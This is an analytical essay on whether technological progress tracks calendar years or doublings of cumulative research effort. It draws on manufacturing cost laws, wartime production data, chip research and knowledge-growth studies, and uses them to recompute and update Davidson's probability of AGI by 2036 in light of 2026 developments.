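If a field has always grown steadily, we can't tell whether its progress follows the calendar or cumulative effort, because years and doublings rise together and any record of progress fits both equally well. To tell them apart, we need a field whose growth changed sharply and a record of its progress afterwards. Economists have studied this problem in factories, where they can measure progress as a fall in the cost of making a product.

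### Two laws of falling costs

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A rival explanation generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. In this general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much the factories make. If C is the cost of one unit and Z is cumulative production, then

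- under Wright's law, C is proportional to Z^(−w)
- under Moore's law, C is proportional to e^(−ut)

where w and u are constants. Cumulative production corresponds to cumulative effort R, so Wright's law is the counterpart of counting doublings, and Moore's law the counterpart of counting years.

The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws are equivalent when production grows exponentially. If Z grows at rate g, then Z^(−w) is proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with u = wg. For example, if cost falls by 20% with each doubling, w is 0.322. If production also grows by 10% a year, g is 0.0953, so u is 0.0307 and cost falls by 3.0% a year. When production grows exponentially, cost data alone can't distinguish the two laws.

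Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the laws on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with records of 10 to 39 years. They fitted each law to the data up to some past year, used it to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Error size varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The fitted values of w were also close to u/g, as Sahal's argument predicts.

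Lafond and colleagues, who derived the formula for how cumulative production smooths out shocks, found much the same in their own data. When one law's cost forecasts were too high, the other's usually were too, by a similar amount.

This near-tie is weak evidence for either law, because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case and yearly output rarely fell much. Even a long break in growth might not have shown which law is more accurate. Suppose that yearly output of the product in the example above has grown steadily and then stays constant for ten years. As in the earlier example of a hiring freeze, cumulative production doubles 0.97 times instead of 1.38, so Wright's law predicts a 19% fall in cost instead of 26%. The final cost is only about 10% higher than under Moore's law. By comparison, when Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of solar electricity eleven years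 ahead, they expected an error of up to about a factor of two in either direction.

### American factories in the Second World War

A much larger break came with the Second World War. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and weapons production later levelled off and fell. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used these changes to separate the effect of experience, their term for cumulative production, from the effect of time.

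The war also removed a problem of cause and effect. In peacetime, falling costs may themselves raise cumulative production, because cheaper products sell better. During the war, the armed forces ordered what the fighting required. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

Ford's M-20 armoured car is a typical case. Monthly output reached 400 in September 1943, dropped steeply by the following spring and never returned to its peak, but the hours of labour per car kept falling. Current output therefore can't have been the main cause. Cumulative output and time both kept rising, though, and one product is not enough to separate them. The economists pooled many products whose output rose and fell differently, and fitted the equation

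change in log C = α + β × (change in log Z)

Here α is the change in cost that comes every month regardless of output, and β measures the effect of experience. They applied it to three datasets:

- monthly records of labour per unit for 152 series, mostly aircraft made at particular plants, with some ships and Ford vehicles
- an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that one of them found in the US National Archives
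- monthly indices of contract prices for seven branches of the War Department.

| | Monthly fall in cost | Monthly growth of experience | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the fall credited to time | Share left for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 6.6% | 20.1% | 14% | 33% | 67% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 7.4% | 4% | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | 7% | 54% | 46% |

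In the labour data, β is −0.217, so the 20.1% monthly growth of experience accounts for 4.4 percentage points of the 6.6% monthly fall, leaving 2.2 points for time. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and time mattered in roughly similar proportions.

The results are most robust for labour per unit. For contract prices, the effect of experience is not statistically significant once the equation includes time, and it disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The correlation between experience and time was still fairly high, between 59% and 86% in the three datasets, but it is often above 90% in studies of peacetime industries.

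The starting stock was hard to estimate here too. The usual assumption that output had already been growing exponentially made no sense for wartime production, so for two of the datasets the economists estimated earlier output from historical statistics. American factories had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, a ratio of 0.2. The economists applied this ratio to the P-61 Black Widow, a fighter with 680 units built during the war, and assumed prior experience equal to building 136 aircraft. Other assumptions often gave time a larger share, but its share could not exceed about 70% without implausible starting stocks.

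"Time" in this equation covers everything that lowered costs without depending on a product's own output, such as better management or knowledge from other industries. The economists had no monthly figures for research on each product, so both shares include some of its effect. If AI research works the same way, some of its progress will come from effort that R leaves out, such as chip design. That progress would continue through a freeze in AI hiring, so calendar time would predict progress better than a pure count of doublings would suggest. But the comparison is loose, because these factories were mostly making fixed designs more cheaply, whereas AGI would be something new.

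### Steady progress in computer chips

Clear changes in growth rate are rarer in research itself. The best-known long record is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones (who also devised the growth model that Davidson uses), John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014, the number working to improve computer chips rose 18-fold, while chip density kept doubling about every two years.

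The 18-fold rise in research effort over 43 years is average growth of 7% a year (g = ln 18/43 = 0.067). If that growth was steady, cumulative research doubled every 10.3 years, and each doubling came with about five doublings of density. In the model A = kR^m, this means m = 5.2 and φ = 0.81. The record therefore fits both constant progress per year and constant progress per doubling of research, although it is sometimes taken as evidence that progress follows the calendar and that extra researchers achieve nothing.

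The record rules out a fixed percentage improvement per researcher-year. If that had held, chip density would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014, because there were 18 times as many researchers.

However, the doubling time for chip density lengthened from one year to 18 months and then to two years, according to *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*. Cumulative effort can explain this slowdown and calendar time alone cannot, because h starts high in a field with little earlier work and then falls towards g. With g at 0.067, h would have been twice its long-run value about ten years after the start, so density would have been doubling every year at that point instead of every two years. The match is suggestive at best, since many technologies also slow down as they mature, and the figures on researchers begin only in 1971.

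### Linear growth of knowledge

The broadest evidence comes from Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*. They analysed 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and found that the number of publications grew exponentially, while a measure of the knowledge in them grew by about the same amount each year. In 7.6 million US patents, a straight line also fitted the growth of knowledge better than an exponential curve.

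Their measure, the knowledge quantification index (KQI), treats each paper as a belief and each citation as a sign that one belief builds on another. It is the difference between two entropies, or measures of uncertainty:

KQI = Shannon entropy − structural entropy

Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty in how citations are spread among papers if we ignore how the papers are connected. Structural entropy is the uncertainty that remains once we account for which papers build on which. The difference is the uncertainty that the structure of the literature removes, and Kang and colleagues interpret this as knowledge.

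Knowledge grew linearly while the number of papers grew exponentially, so knowledge rose by the same amount each year and with each doubling of the number of papers. The result therefore doesn't favour calendar time over doublings. As with chips, it counts only against plain researcher-years, because a later paper adds far less to the index than an earlier one.

*Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount* (2021), an earlier study using the same index, also found that knowledge grew linearly between 1970 and 2020. However, it described the growth in the number of papers in most disciplines as polynomial, which is slower than exponential in the long run. If that is right, doublings became less frequent while knowledge kept growing by the same amount each year, so calendar time fits the growth in knowledge better than the number of doublings does. But polynomial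 and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over fifty years, so this is weak evidence for choosing between the two measures.

The index is also open to doubt because it may grow roughly linearly in any literature that expands exponentially, whatever the papers contain. It is built from entropies, and the Shannon entropy of N equally cited papers is log2 N, which rises by one unit each time N doubles. Kang and colleagues concede that the index is new and not yet widely accepted, and that it ignores the content of papers.

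They tried to confirm the result without the index by collecting 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960. The time from conjecture to proof showed no significant trend, which they interpret as a steady pace of discovery. The test could easily have missed a real change, because it used only 32 yearly averages and the times range from two years for the art gallery problem to 387 for Kepler's conjecture on packing spheres. It also left out every conjecture that was still open or had been disproved.

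In many fields, knowledge grew at one steady rate and then switched to another, often around the time of a highly disruptive paper. The number of publications did not change noticeably at these points. Neither the calendar nor a measure of effort based on publications would have predicted the change in growth rate.

### The fall in pretraining loss

AI had a kink of this kind in 2026. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and measure its errors as loss, or log-perplexity. A lower loss means the model gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5.

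Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A calendar count predicts no change in February 2026. A count of human research effort doesn't predict one either, because cumulative effort, R, can't jump. If each doubling of R lowers loss by the same amount, a sevenfold speed-up requires h = r/R to rise sevenfold, which would take seven times as many researchers almost overnight. The AI workforce has recently grown by between 6% and 50% a year, depending on the definition.

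One explanation is that human effort stayed steady but its results were delayed. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, so it could use a backlog of computing power as soon as it solved the problem.

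The loss figures partly support this. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 equals more than three years of progress at 0.022 a year, so the slow trend before 2026 probably includes a long stretch with almost no improvement. Loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, an average of 0.06 a year. The pace since February is two to three times that average, compared with seven times the 0.022 trend.

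Another explanation is that AI systems now do some of the research. This labour has little history, so it could raise h suddenly, which hiring can't do. If AI work doubled the effective workforce within a few months, h would almost double too. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that extra research labour has already made AI progress roughly twice as fast. He was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

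More computing power for experiments could explain much of the same speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. He argues that the company would have had good reason to expand its computing power in step with AI's contribution, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast.

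Progress may also have become easier because of a new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier speed-up on three of four measures, around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A cause that affected the whole field, such as the passage of time or total research, should have affected both companies at the same time. The different dates fit better with a method that each company adopted at its own pace.

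That method can't directly explain the fall in loss, though. Reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage. Reinforcement learning could have contributed only indirectly, by producing models that helped researchers improve pretraining. Otherwise, the fall must have come from better pretraining techniques, more computing power for pretraining, or both.

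### A burst of solved problems in mathematics

Pretraining loss measures gradual progress, while a forecast of AGI concerns a single event. Solving a famous open problem is closer to a single event. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

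Extrapolating the earlier rate of less than one problem a year over calendar time gives less than half a solution in six months. If the number of mathematicians has grown steadily, extrapolating over doublings of their cumulative effort gives the same result. For human effort alone to explain the burst, the workforce would have to be almost 70 times as large as before.

Counts of solved problems can mislead when a list starts to get more attention. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 entries in an online catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. Such effects are too small to explain a 70-fold rise among the best-known problems, where a forgotten solution is unlikely.

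The new results took very little human time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 problems, and the model produced results on 372, 63% of them full solutions. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary use of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Even if all 4,000 attempts took that long, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about six working years.

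The problems were also not independent trials. Once a general method is good enough for one problem, it may be good enough for many others of similar difficulty, so a gradual improvement in AI could produce a sudden burst of proofs. On Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic scale, if the remaining difficulty of the 100 problems was spread evenly over three powers of ten, solving 32 of them would take roughly 10^(0.32 × 3), or about nine, times as much cumulative effort on each. Cheap AI labour could have supplied that much effort in six months, whereas mathematicians could not.

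Counting mathematicians leaves out most of the human effort behind these proofs, which was AI research. Including the models' work would require converting hours of computation into hours of a mathematician's time. The conversion rate would differ between problems, since the same model solved some in a few hours and made no progress on most of the others.

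## What the choice of count does to a forecast of AGI

A forecaster who counts doublings of cumulative effort needs to estimate the chance that each doubling produces AGI. Davidson suggests that researchers could estimate this directly from how much research other ambitious projects took, but he instead starts from a chance per calendar year and converts it.

He estimates the yearly chance by comparing AGI with other goals, including technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. These rough comparisons lead him to a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100 per year, and he uses 1/300 for his central forecast.

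### From a chance per year to a chance per doubling

The conversion has three steps:

1. Choose an expected growth rate, at which the yearly chance would seem about right. Davidson uses 4.3%, because AI research would have grown at that rate if it had remained a constant share of US research.
2. Set the chance per doubling so that both counts give the same forecast for a field growing at the expected rate.
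3. Replace the expected rate with the actual growth rate of AI research, which he takes to be 11%.

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 has the same effect as 299 imaginary years of failure before 1956, or b = 18.2 doublings at 4.3% growth. If n doublings have since failed, the chance of AGI within the next Δ doublings is

Δ / (b + n + Δ).

The same formula works for calendar years, with 299 in place of b.

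| | Calendar years | Doublings of R |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary failures before 1956 | 299 | 18.2 |
| Failures, 1956–2020 | 64 | 9.6 |
| Trials, 2020–2036 | 16 | 2.41 |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 16/379 = 4.2% | 2.41/30.2 = 8.0% |

These match Davidson's central estimates, except that his table gives the second as 7.9% because of rounding. His first-trial probability is 1/300. Epoch AI's guide gives it as 4%, which is roughly the chance of AGI by 2036 that 1/300 implies.

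We can also measure AI's history in years of a typical research field. Growth of 11% a year produces 0.1044/0.0421 = 2.48 times as many doublings per year as the typical field's 4.3%. By 2020, AI research had therefore gone through the equivalent of 159 years in a typical field, and it would go through another 40 by 2036. The chance of AGI rises less than 2.48-fold because faster growth increases the number of past failures as well as future attempts.

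### How much depends on the inputs

The next table applies the formula to other first-trial probabilities and growth rates, with expected growth still at 4.3%.

| First-trial probability per year | Calendar years | Doublings, 3% growth | Doublings, 11% growth | Doublings, 21% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 7.2% | 13.3% | 15.7% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 5.3% |

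Switching from years to doublings roughly doubles the central estimate, but moving from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises it fourfold, so the choice of unit is not the largest source of uncertainty. The choice also matters less to an optimist. At 1/100, the switch raises the chance by only half, because the additional failures lower the estimate more for someone who expected early success.

With steady growth since 1956, no first-trial probability or growth rate can raise the chance of AGI by 2036 above 16/80, or 20%. Once observed failures far outnumber the imaginary failures assumed in the prior, the chance depends only on the ratio of future to total trials, which steady growth fixes. Laplace's rule gives the same 20%. A later start date loosens this limit considerably. If failures count only from 2000, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 12% when counting calendar years and 25% when counting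 doublings at 16% growth.

Expected growth is harder to choose than actual growth because it describes an assumption behind the yearly chance. Ideally, it would be the average growth rate of the fields that the forecaster compared with AI. Davidson acknowledges that 4.3%, the growth rate of total US research, may be too low. Growth in the total depends mostly on the largest fields, so a few large fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8% could together grow at 4.3%.

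| Expected growth | Imaginary failures, b | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 18.2 doublings | 8.0% |
| 8.6% | 35.6 doublings | 5.1% |
| 11% | 45.0 doublings | 4.2% |

The 8.6% figure is near the top of the growth rates for individual fields in the data he used. His appendix has a table for this case, but its heading wrongly gives expected growth as 4.3%.

The case for a higher rate seems strong to the extent that the yearly chance comes from small, new fields, which can grow quickly from a low base. Rapid growth raises the forecast only if the yearly chance did not already allow for it. At a rate of 8.6%, switching to doublings adds less than one percentage point to the calendar estimate. At 11%, it adds nothing, because AI has grown exactly as expected.

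### Faster growth after 2020

These figures assume one growth rate from 1956 to 2036. Suppose instead that the workforce grew at 11% until 2020 and at 16% afterwards, the speed-up that Davidson describes in a footnote. The next 16 years then contain 2.97 doublings, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is

2.97 / (18.2 + 9.6 + 2.97) = 9.7%.

The forecast probability of AGI is also 9.7% for a field that grew at 16% throughout. Such a field has 3.43 future doublings instead of 2.97, which raises the probability, but it has 13.7 failed doublings instead of 9.6, which lowers the probability by about the same amount.

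It is a mistake to assume that cumulative effort itself starts growing at 16% in 2020, because this combines the slower field's few failures with the faster field's many future doublings. The result is 3.43/(18.2 + 9.6 + 3.43) = 11%.

| First-trial probability per year | 16% growth throughout | 11%, then 16% | 11%, then 16%, ignoring the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 14.8% | 16.0% | 18.0% |
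| 1/300 | 9.7% | 9.7% | 11.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 4.6% |

Slower past growth reduces the number of future doublings by 13% in every row, but the effect of having fewer past failures depends on b. Removing four failures shrinks the formula's denominator by only 5% at 1/1,000, where b is 60.7 doublings, but by 18% at 1/100, where b is 6.0. The two effects cancel at about 1/280, which happens to be close to Davidson's central value.

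If duplicated work means that doubling the workforce multiplies its useful output by only √2, the speed-up is worth 2.76 doublings, and the central estimate falls from 9.7% to 9.0%.

Past AI winters affect the forecast even less. If no one had been hired during the two winters, but growth between 1956 and 2019 had been the same, R would have doubled 10.8 times instead of 11.1. If future doublings stay the same, this changes the forecast by about a tenth of a percentage point.

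### When the shortcut works

Davidson says that forecasters who think growth was slower in the past can get a fairly accurate answer by applying the growth rate they expect for 2020–2036 to the whole period since 1956. The next table compares this shortcut with the full calculation for a field that grew at 11% until 2020.

| Workforce growth after 2020 | Doublings, 2020–2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Shortcut: new rate since 1956 | Mistake: R changes pace at once |
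|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | 1.10 | 3.8% | Meaningless | Meaningless |
| None | 1.42 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 11% | 2.41 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 16% | 2.97 | 9.7% | 9.7% | 11.0% |
| 30% | 4.76 | 14.6% | 12.5% | 17.9% |

The shortcut works well for a modest speed-up but underestimates the chance of AGI after a large one. It gives zero chance under a hiring freeze, although thousands of people would still be doing research. Davidson recommends the shortcut only when growth has risen, so the hiring freeze result shows a limit on its use rather than an error in his footnote.

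The calendar estimate is 4.2% in every row. The estimate by doublings is slightly higher even if the workforce stops growing in 2020, because the existing workforce still adds so much to cumulative research effort. It falls below the calendar estimate only if the workforce shrinks.

### When the workforce stops growing for good

The two counts differ much more in the very long run. The number of AI researchers can't grow at 11% forever, because researchers would soon make up most of the human population. Davidson calculates the probability that nobody has built AGI after a given number of years of effort, assuming the workforce grows for about 150 years and then stays constant.

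| Years of effort | No AGI yet, calendar years | No AGI yet, doublings, 4.3% growth at first | No AGI yet, doublings, 12.9% growth at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 67% | 40% |
| 600 | 33% | 58% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 51% | 32% |

The first two columns start from the same yearly chance of success and match for the first 150 years. Doublings then become so rare that the next 9,850 years of research by a constant workforce add only 8.7. A forecaster who counts years would be almost certain of success by the end of that period.

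Davidson sees the long tail as an advantage for anyone who worries that the calendar count gives too little probability to AGI being extremely difficult. But the long tail also requires a forecaster to believe that almost ten thousand years of work by a large, permanent profession would accomplish about as much as 143 years of research effort growing at 4.3% a year. That is hard to believe of a field that can keep testing new ideas and using inventions from elsewhere.

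### Does elapsed time matter too?

A similar problem arises over much shorter periods. A doubling counts the same however quickly it happens, but some research steps take time no matter how many people work on them.

An emergency hiring programme could make the two counts give very different forecasts. Under steady growth of 11%, past research equals 9.6 years of work by the current workforce. If governments somehow hired 9.6 times as many researchers for one year, R would double during that year. If we count doublings, the chance of AGI in that year would be 1/(18.2 + 9.6 + 1) = 3.5%, the same as for 6.6 years of normal growth. If we count calendar years, it would be 1/364, or 0.3%.

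Both answers seem wrong. So much extra labour must be worth something, but new recruits would duplicate one another's work and wait for the same results. With the √2 correction for duplication, the hiring programme is worth 0.43 doublings, and the chance falls to 1.5%. The corrected count still leaves out any contribution from time itself.

A forecaster can respond by giving some weight to each count. If both start with equal weight, we have to update the weights on the failure to build AGI by 2020. The calendar count gave this failure a probability of 299/363 = 82%, while the doubling count gave it 18.2/27.8 = 65%. The weight on doublings therefore falls to 65/(65 + 82) = 44%, and the combined chance of AGI by 2036 is

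0.44 × 8.0% + 0.56 × 4.2% = 5.9%,

which is also Davidson's result for this mixture. If the weights stayed equal, the answer would be 6.1%. He shows that refusing to update them leads to inconsistent predictions, since the forecaster would get different answers depending on whether they combined the forecasts once or year by year.

The wartime production records support some mixture of this kind, but they can't tell us the right weights for AI.

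### Is rapid hiring a sign of progress?

Davidson says that the recent growth in AI research is evidence of impressive progress, which the doubling count ignores.

The omission makes his estimate too low if hiring follows real advances. But hiring can also follow fashion. AI research expanded quickly during the expert systems boom of the 1980s, and that growth did not mean AGI was near.

A forecaster also risks counting the same progress twice. If companies hired more researchers because AI systems had improved, the forecaster already counts that improvement when adjusting the estimate for what the systems can do. It would be simpler to leave the number of attempts as it is and judge progress directly, as long as direct evidence is available.

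Someone isolated since 1956 sees only the headcount and nothing about the field's achievements, so a sudden rise should probably make them somewhat more optimistic about AGI than the formula implies. Nobody seems to have estimated by how much.

### Is research a series of trials at all?

Other critics reject the framework itself. In a LessWrong forum discussion of Epoch AI's guide, one commenter called the framework useless because AGI research has no clear first trial, let alone one whose chance of success is related to that of all later trials. This objection applies whether trials are counted in years or in doublings.

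Davidson agrees that research is not literally a series of independent trials, but replies that we can ignore the trials and treat the formula as a belief about the total time or effort that AGI requires. To test whether another reasonable belief would give a very different answer, he compares his calendar estimate with two alternatives that start from the same first-trial probability.

| First-trial probability per year | Davidson's distribution | Yearly chance never falls after failures | Equal chance for every year, as seen from 1956 |
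|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15% | 16% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

He concludes that a different distribution would probably change the result by less than a factor of two. The choice between years and doublings also changes the result by about a factor of two, so the reply does not show that the gap between 4% and 8% is meaningful.

Some models also give forecasts outside this range. Suppose that AGI still requires three independent achievements, and that researchers have tried and failed to make each one for 64 years. Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Davidson considers full independence an extreme assumption, because progress on one part of AGI would probably help with the others.

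The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed a draft for Open Philanthropy, had a narrower concern. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), he was more comfortable using such a simple model to estimate the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving than the date by which it has a small chance. If the true distribution peaks in the middle, a curve that falls from the start will be most misleading about early dates. The 4% and 8% estimates are small, early probabilities of the kind he meant.

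### The 2021 forecast in late 2026

Davidson's final estimate of AGI by 2036 was also about 8%, but it drew on more than the doubling count. He initially gave 30% weight each to calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and 10% to AGI being impossible. His low and high estimates were 1% and 18%.

In a January 2023 review of AI forecasts, Epoch AI rated Davidson's model the best of those that rely on general historical patterns. Its staff gave the model a weight of 0.28, compared with 0.50 for Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates the computation AGI needs from comparisons with the brain and evolution. Davidson's median date for AGI was after 2100 and Cotra's was 2052. Epoch AI also combined forecasts from individuals and groups who used no explicit model, and got a median of 2045. It suggested that these forecasters were using a lot of information that none of the models included.

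All of these forecasts are now out of date. Even in 2021, Davidson's near-term estimates were too high because they left out what AI systems had achieved. He noted that AI systems were not close to matching people at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. For anyone who thought this ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, he lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

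By late 2026, the same kind of evidence suggests an earlier date. AI systems have proved some of the most-discussed open conjectures in mathematics, and they do part of the research that improves AI. A forecaster who ignored such evidence in 2021 lost some information about the next few years, but ignoring it now means losing most of what we know about how close AGI is.

If we nevertheless count 2021–2026 as six more years of failure, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10/379 = 2.6% counting by calendar years and 1.51/30.2 = 5.0% counting by doublings at 11% growth. Both are lower than the 2020 estimates, mainly because 2036 is closer. For the 16 years from 2026 to 2042, the doubling count gives 7.7%, almost as much as the 8.0% it gave for 2020–2036.

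The growth that AI research really had makes these estimates less certain. Suppose that R doubled 7.9 times between 1956 and 1995, which assumes growth of 15% a year throughout, and 2.6 times between 1995 and 2012. Publications in computer science imply another 1.8 doublings by the end of 2026, with R then growing at 8.3% a year. If the workforce keeps growing at 6.3%, the next ten years contain 1.10 doublings, and the chance is

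1.10 / (18.2 + 12.3 + 1.10) = 3.5%.

The rough estimate that the number of AI authors grows by 17% a year gives 2.5 doublings of cumulative research effort since 2012, another 2.2 by 2036, and a 6.5% chance of AGI by then. The disagreement about recent growth therefore affects the forecast about as much as the choice between counting years and counting doublings.

These figures count only human researchers. The next table shows what happens if AI labour suddenly multiplies the effective workforce at the end of 2026 and the workforce then grows at 6.3% a year.

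| Effective workforce at the end of 2026 | Doublings, 2026–2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1.10 | 3.5% |
| 2 times as large | 1.72 | 5.3% |
| 10 times as large | 3.64 | 10.7% |
| 100 times as large | 6.85 | 18.4% |

Under the doubling count, a hundredfold increase in research labour raises the chance of AGI only about fivefold. The calendar count would leave the chance at 2.6%, which is hard to defend if research has grown a hundredfold. But the doubling count may also respond too weakly, because it still uses a chance per doubling that Davidson derived from a yearly chance for human research fields. If AI can automate most research, it must already be able to do many of the tasks in the definition of AGI, so AGI should be closer than the formula implies.

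Some recent models of AI progress leave out accumulated effort. In Tadepalli's formula for the acceleration at Anthropic, the pace of progress depends only on current labour and computing power, so progress stays faster for as long as the extra labour remains. In Davidson's 2021 model, the pace depends on h = r/R, so the benefit fades as the extra work accumulates in R. With the publication figures above, suddenly doubling the workforce makes R grow twice as fast at first, 1.5 times as fast after five years and 1.3 times as fast after ten.

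This difference is small when explaining a few months of progress at one company, because R hardly changes in that time, but it is large in a forecast to 2036. A forecaster who extends the short-term formula for ten years assumes that a larger workforce permanently speeds up progress, which Jones's economic model allows only if φ is 1.
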